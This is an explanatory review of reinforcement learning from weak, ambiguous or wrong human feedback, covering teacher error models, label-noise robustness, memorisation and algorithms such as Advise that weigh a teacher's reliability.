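# Learning from unreliable human feedback: can a model resist or reject feedback that is weak, ambiguous or wrong?

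## What a feedback-augmented learner is and how human feedback goes wrong

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people's reactions to a system's behaviour influence what it does later. The reaction may be a button press, a score out of ten, a spoken correction or a hand that pushes a robot's arm aside. The approach appeals to researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not program. But their feedback is infrequent, vague and sometimes wrong, so a system that learns from all of it will learn some of the mistakes.

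A *feedback-augmented learner* receives human feedback and also has another source of information about the task, such as a reward from its environment, knowledge from earlier training, or a program that checks answers. The *teacher* gives the feedback and can be a person, a program that simulates a person, or a device that reads a person's reactions.

Suppose a robot arm is learning to make coffee. It has to insert a capsule, set a cup under the spout, press the button and deliver the cup. A sensor in the delivery tray gives it 10 points when a full cup arrives and no points otherwise. A person occasionally says "right" or "wrong". The sensor is an *independent check*, meaning evidence about the right answer that does not come from the person giving feedback. If the person says "wrong" at every step of an attempt that ends in a full cup, the sensor's reward is some evidence that the feedback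 was wrong.

### The learning problem

Most research on such learners uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the robot is in a *state* (where the gripper is, whether a cup is under the spout). It takes an *action*, such as moving left or closing the gripper, and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The robot learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards for less than sooner ones.

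Two more quantities help describe how people teach. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the robot follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the robot first takes action a and then follows that policy. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the robot's usual behaviour in that state.

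The coffee robot's reward is *sparse*. An untrained arm may need many attempts to deliver one full cup, and even then the 10 points do not show which of several hundred movements helped. A "right" when the capsule clicks into place provides some of the missing information. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) studied this arrangement in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where the learner collected points from the game and also received "right" or "wrong" labels after some of its actions. The paper treated a label as a statement about the action rather than as extra points. A coffee robot that counts praise as points may repeatedly pick up the cup and put it down again, earning a "right" each time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier studies had often run into such loops.

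### Feedback that trains and feedback that the model reads

Human feedback can enter a learner in two ways that people often confuse. It can change the *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. When a teacher says "wrong", a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the robot becomes less likely to repeat the action in similar states, and the adjustment remains after the session ends. Feedback can also be an input, like a camera image. A robot whose network receives "wrong, the cup is too far left" as input can move the cup at once without any change to its weights. A *recurrent network*, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state from each step to the next, can keep a trace of the comment in that hidden state, but the correction is lost once the trace fades or the session ends.

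A mistaken comment therefore does different damage depending on how it is used. It misleads the model while it remains in the context if it is given as input, but it can distort behaviour until later training corrects it if it is used as a training signal. Resisting feedback also means different things in the two cases. During training, it means making a small update or none. When the comment is an input, it means reading the comment and not following it. A model may be good at one kind of resistance and poor at the other.

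Some systems combine the two. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback (2026)*, a language model that simulates people in social situations gives an answer, reads a written reflection on it, and answers again. Training then pushes the model to give the improved answer on its first attempt.

### Kinds of feedback

Feedback is *weak* if it is rare or carries little information, *ambiguous* if its meaning is unclear, and *wrong* if it approves a bad action or condemns a good one. Every kind of feedback can be weak, ambiguous or wrong, as the coffee robot example shows.

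| Kind | Weak | Ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: "right" or "wrong" | It gives no hint of what to do instead | "Wrong" may refer to the last movement or the whole attempt | The word comes late and lands on the next movement |
| Scalar: a rating from 0 to 10 | The teacher gives nearly every attempt a 6 | One teacher's 7 is another's 5 | The teacher's standard drifts, and a worse attempt scores higher |
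| Corrective: "move left", or a push on the arm | It covers a single step | A push shows a direction but no reason | The teacher misjudges where the spout is |
| Preference: a choice between two recorded attempts | The attempts are almost identical | The teacher may be comparing speed or spillage | The teacher remembers only how each clip ended |
| Takeover: the person seizes the controls | It happens only when things look bad | The fault may lie many steps back | The robot was about to succeed |
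| Words: "careful with the cup" | The remark is too vague to act on | "Thanks" may be mere politeness | The speaker misdescribes what happened |
| Brain signals: electrodes register a reaction to an apparent error | The signal is faint | The person may be surprised by a good but unexpected move | The decoding software misreads the recording |

The kinds of feedback also differ in how much they can convey. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning (2020)* points out that recommending one action out of eight conveys up to three bits of information, while a yes-or-no verdict conveys up to one. But a person can give a verdict without knowing the solution. Words can convey even more, though often imprecisely. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior (2026)*, twelve people corrected a robot arm in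 their own language. The paper's method learned what they wanted, while the comparison methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features from the corrections.

### How people actually teach

People do not reliably give the same feedback when they see the same behavior twice. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 crowdworkers 100 short clips of a robot reaching for a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. Half of the workers called each action good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. On the repeat, the binary group gave the same verdict 76.3 percent of the time, while the scalar group gave the same number only 25.2 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from the number of options, since random answers would match half of the time with two options and about 9 percent of the time with eleven.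 If a difference of up to two points counts as agreement, the scalar figure rises to 77.7 percent. The study also found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of feedback tracked the quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate. However, 27 of the 45 scalar raters changed their pattern of feedback significantly between the two viewings, compared with 15 of the 45 binary raters. Scalar raters also differed more from one another.

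Human feedback can also go wrong because it arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues give the usual human delay as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the robot in their experiments made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a comment could arrive 6 to 24 decisions after the one it was about. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, twenty students helped a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ten judged the car's last action and ten recommended the next one, with half a second to respond. The recommendations were correct almost twice as often as the judgments. The proposed explanation is that the best direction stays the same over many neighbouring steps, so late advice usually still fits, whereas a late judgment is applied to a different action because an untrained car chooses almost at random. The experiment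 did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the mistakes in the recommendations, which clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes.

Takeovers have the same weakness, with larger delays. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked the moment at which they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second, between viewings, and for one operator 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The paper's training scheme deducts a point for the step just before a takeover, so a late operator may penalise a harmless step. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report from their earlier work that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot looks competent.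 Timing can still be useful, since their model predicted a person's goal better from the first moments of a correction when it took the timing into account, although timing added little to finer estimates of what the task required.

Teachers also judge a learner against its own record. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of that route received an average of +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched a passable one and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one. On average, people rewarded the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier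 behaviour. This resembles the advantage, which is positive for a mediocre action while the learner usually does worse and turns negative once the learner usually does better. Software that counts the "rights" and "wrongs" for each action would therefore record a sensible teacher as inconsistent.

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) found the same habit among 34 people who watched robots learn two tasks and wrote down how they would help. In their 204 answers, participants judged the robots sometimes by the demands of the task and sometimes by past or expected progress. Some said they would deliberately hold back so that the robot could explore, and others said they would rather add a sensor or remove an obstacle than comment. The participants could not intervene, so their answers show what they would like to do, which may differ from what they would do when teaching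 live.

A teacher's silence can carry information. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 volunteers gave no verdict on 30 percent of the Pac-Man moves they watched. The learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even when the experimenters had told the teachers that silence would mean disapproval. This result may not generalise, because the recorded moves were much better than random ones and a learner gained from approving all of them. People's explicit verdicts also lean towards praise. In the valley experiment, where teachers pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove, 66 percent of verdicts were positive on average.

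Reactions that people do not intend as feedback are even harder to interpret. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People laughed at 35 percent of the robot's errors, but they also laughed outside the errors in 33 percent of visits. A visit lasts much longer than an error, so laughter may still be some evidence of an error. People also reacted to other people, phones and their surroundings, especially when they were in groups.

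Brain recordings can provide feedback without a deliberate response, but the decoder that interprets them makes mistakes. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot misbehave. The decoder recognised most people's reactions with 70 to 90 percent accuracy, but did barely better than chance for some. Replaying these signals to a simulated arm with a sparse reward still helped. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of trials, compared with none when it had only the sparse reward.

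### Random and systematic error

The *error rate* is the share of feedback signals that are wrong. Two teachers with the same error rate can pose different problems. A *random error* is equally likely in any situation, such as a finger slipping on a button. Often errors are more likely in some situations, as they were in the middle of the valley, but not every judgement there is wrong. A *systematic error* recurs in the same situations because the teacher misunderstands or cannot see something. For example, a person who can't see the capsule holder from where they stand may say "right" every time the robot closes it empty.

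Suppose a person comments equally often on each of the five steps in making coffee, and 20 percent of the comments are wrong. If the errors are random, each step receives about four correct comments for every wrong one. If the errors are systematic, four steps may receive only correct comments and the fifth only wrong ones, and more comments from the same person will only reinforce the mistake.

Consistency tests cannot distinguish these cases. Yu and colleagues measured 76.3 percent self-agreement, which would correspond to an error rate of roughly 14 percent if every clip had one right answer and all errors were random. But a worker who misunderstood the task in the same way twice would agree with himself perfectly. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their algorithm treats each judgement as independent, even though a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge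 it again.

### Simulated teachers

Much of the evidence about unreliable feedback comes from software that simulates a human teacher, for practical reasons. *CueLearner (2025)*, a study of robot navigation and billiards, used simulated teachers for most of its experiments because having people label so many repeated runs would have been impractical.

The basic simulated teacher has two parameters, which Griffith and colleagues call likelihood (L), the probability that the teacher comments on an action, and consistency (C), the probability that a comment is correct. The error rate is 1 − C. They tested a perfect teacher (L = 1, C = 1), one that commented rarely but always correctly (L = 0.1, C = 1), one that commented on every action but was barely more accurate than chance (L = 1, C = 0.55), and one in between (L = 0.5, C = 0.8). Experimenters can also take the values from a study of real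 users, as *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios (2022)* did.

*B-Pref (2021)* offers a wider range of teachers for preference feedback. They can choose noisily, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip a comparison when both clips are poor, or flip their answer with a fixed probability. *RIME (2024)* uses the same family of teachers, including one who declares a tie when the two clips earn nearly equal reward. The teacher who flips answers with a fixed probability makes only random errors, so success with that teacher doesn't show that a model can resist systematic errors.

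The two-parameter model of the teacher leaves out most of what real teachers do. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors arise only on the way to the learner, and they do not model delayed feedback. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping* objected that good trainers are inconsistent on purpose. The reviewer's example was teaching a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and then only for pulling it. The researchers replied that early feedback would only steer exploration, and that the learner's own experience of reward would sustain the behaviour afterwards. That reply assumes the learner receives a reward independent of the trainer's feedback, which not every learner does.

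Tests with simulated teachers can understate how well a method works with people. On the harder of two Pac-Man boards, Cederborg and colleagues' learner averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with a simulated one and 413 with people. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and criticized good moves that belonged to other strategies, while people accepted several ways to win. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning (2021)* also warns that results with simulated teachers can differ from results with people, and calls for research into which features of human feedback explain the difference.

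### Five views and two disputed questions

Researchers disagree about what a learner should do with such teachers. Some expect occasional errors to average out because correct signals outnumber them. Others think the learner should estimate how reliable its teacher is and weight the feedback accordingly. Advocates of filtering propose a *confidence threshold*, the estimated reliability below which the learner does not use a signal. It would *abstain* on anything below the threshold, neither following the signal nor reversing it. Another proposal is to train the model itself to judge feedback, accepting sound corrections and rejecting bad ones. Others oppose all of these views and argue that the learner should obey feedback even when it has doubts, since those doubts may rest on errors it cannot detect.

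Two narrower questions remain in dispute. One is whether recurrent networks resist sparse wrong feedback without a mechanism designed to do so. The other is whether refusing doubtful feedback helps over weeks of learning. Refusal may prevent a *false accept*, in which the learner mistakes a reaction to a failure, such as a polite "thank you", for approval and learns from it. But it may also discard a correction that the learner needed.

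## The view that occasional errors average out

If a teacher is right more often than wrong and makes mistakes at random, correct signals will outnumber wrong ones in any situation that comes up often enough. On this view, a feedback-augmented learner needs only more feedback, not a special defence against wrong feedback.

### The arithmetic

If "right" counts as +1 and "wrong" as −1, and the error rate is e, a good action receives an average signal of (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, and a bad action receives the negative of that. As long as e is below one half, errors shrink the average signal without changing its sign. For a good action, the average is 0.8 at a 10 percent error rate, 0.4 at 30 percent and 0.1 at 45 percent.

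The random scatter in an average of n independent comments shrinks only as 1/√n, so detecting a signal one tenth as strong takes a hundred times as many comments. By Hoeffding's inequality, if e is the error rate, the chance that most of the n comments are wrong is at most exp(−n(1 − 2e)²/2). The number of comments needed for the same guarantee therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with error-free feedback, that is about 1.6 times as many at a 10 percent error rate, 6 times at 30 percent and 100 times at 45 percent.

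If five people independently judge the same movement and each errs 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err, which happens about 6 percent of the time. With nine people, the majority is wrong about 2 percent of the time. But if each person errs 45 percent of the time, the majority of five is still wrong about 41 percent of the time.

When feedback is wrong 50 percent of the time, "right" is equally likely after a good action and a bad one, so even a million such comments carry no information about which actions are good. Above 50 percent, the comments become informative again because the opposite of each one is more likely to be true. A learner that knew this could reverse them, but one that did not would learn the wrong behaviour.

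The 50 percent limit assumes that the teacher errs equally often on good and bad actions. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general measure, J, which is 1 minus the share of bad answers marked right minus the share of good answers marked wrong. If the two shares are equal, J is 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. If they differ, feedback with a low error rate can still be useless. For example, if a robot acts well 90 percent of the time and its teacher says "right" to everything, the teacher's error rate is only 10 percent, but J is zero and the praise carries no information. This matters because people's verdicts lean towards praise.

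Rad and colleagues apply the measure to a common way of training language models, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a grader passes or fails each one, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average. They derive an equation for p, the probability of a bad answer:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the grades. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the grader is. If J is zero, p doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, bad answers come to dominate. The team tested this by adding artificial errors to the grading of Python programs written by a small language model. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

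Grading errors can still slow learning considerably. With a perfect grader, the error rate p eventually falls as 1/t², so cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes about 3.2 times as long. If the grader sometimes marks correct answers wrong, p falls only as 1/t, and the same improvement takes ten times as long. The model must also produce a correct answer occasionally, since training otherwise has nothing to reinforce.

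### Experiments with error-prone teachers

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, tested binary feedback at several error rates. A simulated robot learned to sort objects and navigate a maze while a simulated teacher judged every action. Each judgement raised or lowered the robot's preference for that action in that state by a fixed amount. The table shows how many steps it took for 99 percent of 1,000 training sessions to reach efficient behaviour, with the slowdown relative to error-free feedback in brackets.

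| Error rate | Slowdown expected from 1/(1 − 2e)² | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 892 (1.8) | 871 (2.2) |
| 30% | 6.3 | 4,065 (8.1) | 5,681 (14.5) |
| 50% | no amount is enough | never | never |

The robot learned at a 30 percent error rate and failed at 50 percent, as expected from the arithmetic, but errors slowed it more than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the formula covers a single judgement, while the robot must get many states right at once to behave efficiently, so one unlucky state can delay the whole session. The 99 percent criterion also gives extra weight to the slowest sessions.

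Sharing evidence between states reduced the harm from wrong comments. In another version of the experiment, the teacher also made gestures, such as pointing left, whose meaning the robot had to work out. Since the same gesture applied in many states, a comment in one state helped the robot in the others. When the gestures were correct and 30 percent of the comments were wrong, the robot learned the maze within 135 steps, faster than it did from error-free comments alone.

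Errors in corrections can average out too. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and to drive a simulated racing car. A simulated teacher told the learner to increase or decrease its current action, and gave wrong corrections at a set rate. The learner stored recent corrections in a buffer and trained on random samples of them along with the new ones. Over 30 runs, it learned better on average from corrections that were wrong 20 percent of the time than a learner without a buffer did from perfect corrections. The buffer also let the learner train on each correction more than once, so the comparison is better evidence that reusing corrections helps than that errors do little harm.

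In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small robot car to navigate a physical maze using feedback from a person's facial expressions. A happy expression counted as approval, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness counted as disapproval. The recognition software reversed about 15 percent of the signals, but the car still learned to navigate. It estimated task reward and human approval separately, and the weight on approval shrank by 0.01 percent at every step, so the task reward eventually dominated. By the formula, a learner should need about twice as much feedback at a 15 percent error rate. The video demonstration can't test this because it included no run with error-free recognition, so it doesn't show how much the errors hindered learning or how far the task reward made up for them.

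### What image classifiers could tolerate

Early evidence that labelling errors average out came from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. The network still recognised 91 percent of new digits.

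Their explanation was that each training update averages over a batch of images. Random labels push the network in conflicting directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels pushes consistently one way. Larger batches made the networks more robust, as expected if this explanation is right.

These networks could learn even though 89 percent of their labels were wrong, because the errors were spread over nine wrong digits and the correct digit was still the most common label. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, some deep networks can tolerate evenly spread errors up to a rate of (K − 1)/K for K classes. The limit is 90 percent for ten classes and 50 percent for two, as when a teacher says only "right" or "wrong".

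Both results require a great deal of data. To reach 90 percent accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues' network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The total rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000, far more than one person could give a robot. The experiment also added random labels to a fixed set of correct ones, whereas a teacher who makes more mistakes in the same number of comments gives fewer correct ones. The robustness broke down once one particular wrong label became about as common as the right one.

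### Few signals and large updates

Human teachers often comment on a situation only once. If a teacher with a 20 percent error rate comments once on each of 1,000 situations, about 200 of the comments will be wrong, and there will be no other comments on the same situations to correct them. The learner can still combine comments from similar situations, as Najar and colleagues' robot did with gestures, but it has to know which situations are similar.

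Missing feedback can be a problem even without errors. When Najar and colleagues' teacher gave correct feedback on 90 percent of the possible combinations of state and action and none on the rest, 784 of the 1,000 sorting sessions never reached the most efficient behaviour. Adding a task reward reduced the failures to 58. When the teacher instead commented on every action but made mistakes, the task reward brought no significant improvement. The team did not test feedback that was both rare and wrong, though they expected the task reward to help more there.

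Averaging also requires each signal to have a small effect. Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate m of whether an action is good, and after each comment f moves it by a fraction a of the difference:

m ← m + a(f − m)

If a is 0.5 and m starts at zero, the latest comment outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so a single mistake reverses the learner's estimate however much correct feedback came before it. If a is 0.1 and the teacher has a 20 percent error rate, the estimate for a good action settles around 0.6. It then takes five wrong comments in a row to turn the estimate negative, and the probability that any given five comments are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. With the smaller a, the learner also responds more slowly when the teacher has a good reason to change their mind. A recurrent network might keep a similar running average in its hidden state.

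Rolnick and colleagues found the same trade-off in image recognition, where the best learning rate fell as the labels got noisier. A rate that worked best with clean labels made training unstable once they added wrong labels.

Giving feedback too much weight relative to the task reward can also be harmful. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) trained a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles, partly using brain recordings from twelve people who had watched a robot. Software estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error and turned it into a reward of 0.5 − p, so an uncertain reading had little effect. The researchers multiplied this reward by a weight and added it to a sparse task reward.

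The arm succeeded in 22 percent of trials with the task reward alone, 37 percent when the brain signals had a weight of 0.3, and 14 percent at a weight of 0.5. The standard deviations were 32 to 45 percentage points, so the exact best weight is uncertain. At 0.3, the brain signals sped up learning for nearly all twelve people. Kim and colleagues suggest that higher weights amplified the noise in the recordings and made the arm too cautious. Consistent with greater caution, the arm had its fewest collisions at 0.5. The decoder may also have made systematic errors, which more training would not average out.

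### Errors that repeat

Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. Even a vote among five people fails if none of them can see the capsule holder.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier reports that language models can learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset behind some of these reports, in which every answer was supposed to be wrong, and found that at least 16 percent were right. After they removed the correct answers, training on the rest gave 8 to 10 percent lower accuracy than training on clean data. When half the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by at least 3 percent even with the best of the training methods they tried, and when 10 percent were wrong, it fell by about 1.5 percent.

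The small loss at low error rates gives the averaging view some support, since the model could learn general skills from the correctly marked questions. But wrong answers also did harm. When Zhu and Kang gave the model several attempts at each problem, the version trained entirely on wrong answers solved fewer than the model had before training. The wrong answers had come from the same model and were mistakes it already tended to make, so it could easily reproduce them, and its average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct answers.

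Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They checked 600 examples, each pairing a question about a database with a query meant to answer it, and found errors in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than models trained on corrected versions. A method designed to compensate for independent errors did not reliably help.

These findings are compatible with Rad and colleagues' theory. If the answer key for one question is wrong, correct answers always fail and the wrong answer in the key always passes. J is then negative for that question if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, even if the grader is right on most other questions. More training on that question makes the model worse at it. An average error rate doesn't show this because it combines questions where feedback helps with questions where it does harm.

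### Memorisation and the feedback–truth gap

Even a random error is repeated if the learner trains on it many times. Neural networks usually pass through their training data many times, so if a picture of a 3 is labelled as an 8, the network receives the same wrong correction on every pass. A large enough network can eventually learn the wrong label by heart, a failure called *memorisation*. It then reproduces more of the labels it was given but becomes no better, or even worse, at recognising new pictures.

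Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, argue that something similar happens whenever a learner absorbs feedback faster than it can evaluate the task. Their model has a fast process that follows feedback and a slow process that works out the truth. After the correct answer changes by an amount Δ, the difference between the two at time t is:

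gap(t) = Δ(e^(−α_slow t) − e^(−α_fast t))

The α terms are the speeds of the two processes. The gap is zero if the speeds are equal and grows as they diverge. It peaks at a quarter of Δ when the fast process is twice as fast as the slow one, and at about 70 percent of Δ when it is ten times as fast.

The formula alone does not show that fast learning is harmful. It contains no error rate, so it predicts a gap even when all the feedback is correct. When the task really changes, the fast process is also closer to the new truth at first. The claim that learners favour feedback over truth therefore depends on the experiments.

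Schonfeld and Wisnia measured the gap between neural networks' accuracy on their training labels and their accuracy on separate, correctly labelled data. On five datasets, the gap appeared in more than 90 percent of the conditions with 40 percent wrong labels and disappeared when the labels were clean. They then compared ordinary networks with networks that had fewer connections and less capacity to memorise, in 2,700 training runs on 30 datasets. The restricted networks did better on 93 percent of the datasets when 40 percent of the labels were wrong, but on only 57 percent when the labels were clean. This is good evidence that memorisation does damage and that limiting it helps.

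The two human datasets are less conclusive. In one, 292 people chose between two options that rewarded them 75 and 25 percent of the time, and these rates occasionally swapped. After a swap, people's choices followed the latest rewards more closely than they followed the better option, but the gap peaked within about five trials and closed within 15 to 20. The paper says that people with larger gaps recovered faster, but it reports a positive correlation between gap size and the number of trials needed to recover, which would mean that they recovered more slowly.

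The other dataset contained brain recordings from 25 people. The researchers could not detect the objectively correct answer in the recordings, so they used each person's expectation before the feedback as the "truth". The result therefore compares feedback with people's expectations, which may be wrong. None of the experiments involved a reinforcement learner with a human teacher, and Schonfeld and Wisnia list reinforcement learning as future work.

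### Stored advice

Because human feedback is scarce, some learners reuse it. In *persistent advising*, a learner stores its teacher's recommendations and follows them again in similar situations. This increases the effect of both good and bad advice. One wrong recommendation followed a hundred times looks like a hundred pieces of evidence, although the teacher made only one mistake.

*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) tested this approach with a simulated adviser that recommended actions on half of the steps. One task was to make a four-legged robot walk. When the learner could reuse advice only in identical situations, it never reused any, because the robot was never in exactly the same position twice. When a neural network picked out similar situations, the learner reused advice about 120,000 times.

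The robot learned faster early in training, but Liang and Cruz found that the method was still sensitive to errors when the adviser was right only 90 percent of the time. They point out that the network finds advice from similar situations without checking whether that advice was good. Their experiment did not separate the harm done by new errors from the harm done by repeating old ones. Old advice could also become unsuitable as the robot improved. When similarity was defined loosely, the robot kept using such advice late in training and never settled on a good policy.

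Pérez-Dattari and colleagues' learner also reused feedback and benefited despite the errors, perhaps because it used stored feedback differently from the walking robot. In the pole-balancing task, its buffer held only the latest 200 corrections and 50 of them were mixed into each update, so a wrong correction had limited influence and soon dropped out. The walking robot acted directly on the average of up to five stored recommendations, so a single bad one could make up a fifth or more of the movement it carried out.

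## The view that a learner should estimate how reliable its teacher is

Simple averaging gives a careless teacher's comments the same weight as a careful teacher's. A learner with an accurate estimate of how often each teacher is right could adjust after a few comments from the careful one but require many more from the careless one. That estimate is hard to make because a learner that needs a teacher usually can't distinguish correct comments from wrong ones.

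### How Advise weighs comments

Much of the work on this approach builds on Advise, the algorithm that Griffith and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping*. For each action in each state, Advise counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones. If the difference is D and the teacher's consistency is C, the probability that the action is good is:

C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Before any comments, D is zero and the probability is one half. Each additional "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8 but only 1.22 when C is 0.55. With D = 3, the probability is 0.98 for the better teacher and 0.65 for the worse one. With the worse teacher, D has to reach 21 to give a probability of 0.98. For a good action, that takes about 210 comments on average, compared with about 5 to reach D = 3 with the better teacher.

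A teacher's feedback has no effect if C is 0.5, and the formula reverses the teacher's verdicts if C is lower. The formula doesn't include L, the probability that the teacher comments at all. When comments are rare, D stays near zero and the learner relies mostly on its own experience.

Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher has one best action in mind for each state, so a "right" for one action counts against the others. To choose between actions, Advise takes two probabilities for each action, one from the feedback and one from the learner's own experience of reward, and multiplies them. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

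Suppose the rewards the coffee robot has received give moving left a probability of 90 percent and moving right 10 percent, and a teacher with C = 0.8 approves once when it moves right. The feedback favours right by 0.8 to 0.2. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0.08 for right and 0.18 for left, so the robot now moves right 31 percent of the time. After three such approvals, it moves right 88 percent of the time. But if further rewards raise the reward-based probability of left to 99.9 percent, the same three approvals leave only a 6 percent chance of moving right.

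This works only if the learner is appropriately uncertain about what it has learned from rewards. Griffith and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a range of plausible values for each action. But it tended to become certain too quickly, and they had to tune its exploration by hand.

### Results in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that turn labels into points. Reward shaping adds the points to the game's own reward. Action biasing keeps them separate and uses them only when choosing an action. Control sharing switches between following the feedback and following what the learner has learned from the game. The table shows how much each method increased total reward over 300 games compared with a learner that had no teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. Negative numbers mean the feedback reduced the reward.

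| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comments, always correct (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Always comments, 55% correct (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Comments on 10% of actions, always correct (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
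| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Comments on 50% of actions, 80% correct (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise's clearest advantage was in Pac-Man with the teacher whose feedback was barely better than chance. Advise did almost as well as it would have without feedback, while the other methods did worse than they would have without it. But with the 80 percent correct teacher in Pac-Man, action biasing gained 0.25 and Advise only 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing relied too heavily on the feedback, but that comments were frequent enough for this to push the learner towards the goal without trapping it in loops.

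The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because it was given the teacher's true consistency while the other methods used settings tuned for a perfect teacher. A further test showed that the best setting for action biasing depends on C. In Pac-Man with the 55 percent correct teacher, the best number of points to attach to a label was zero, which means ignoring the teacher. The best settings for the other methods also depended on the size of the game. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, those methods had almost no effect, while Advise still helped.

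Advise counts labels separately for each state, so it is of little use to a robot that is never in exactly the same position twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises from labelled situations to similar ones. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### When the learner has the wrong estimate

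Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with incorrect values of C, using a teacher who was right 80 percent of the time and commented on half of the actions. With C set to 0.55, Advise learned about as slowly as it did without a teacher. With C set to 1.0, it learned faster than it did with the true value of 0.8.

The test conditions probably explain the second result. The teacher commented often, so most of the labels for a given action were soon correct, and a learner that fully trusted them wasted less time exploring. But if C is exactly 1, a single "wrong" label reduces an action's probability to zero, and no reward can raise it again because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. They recommend using the closest overestimate of the true value, but this is hard to do without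 knowing the true value.

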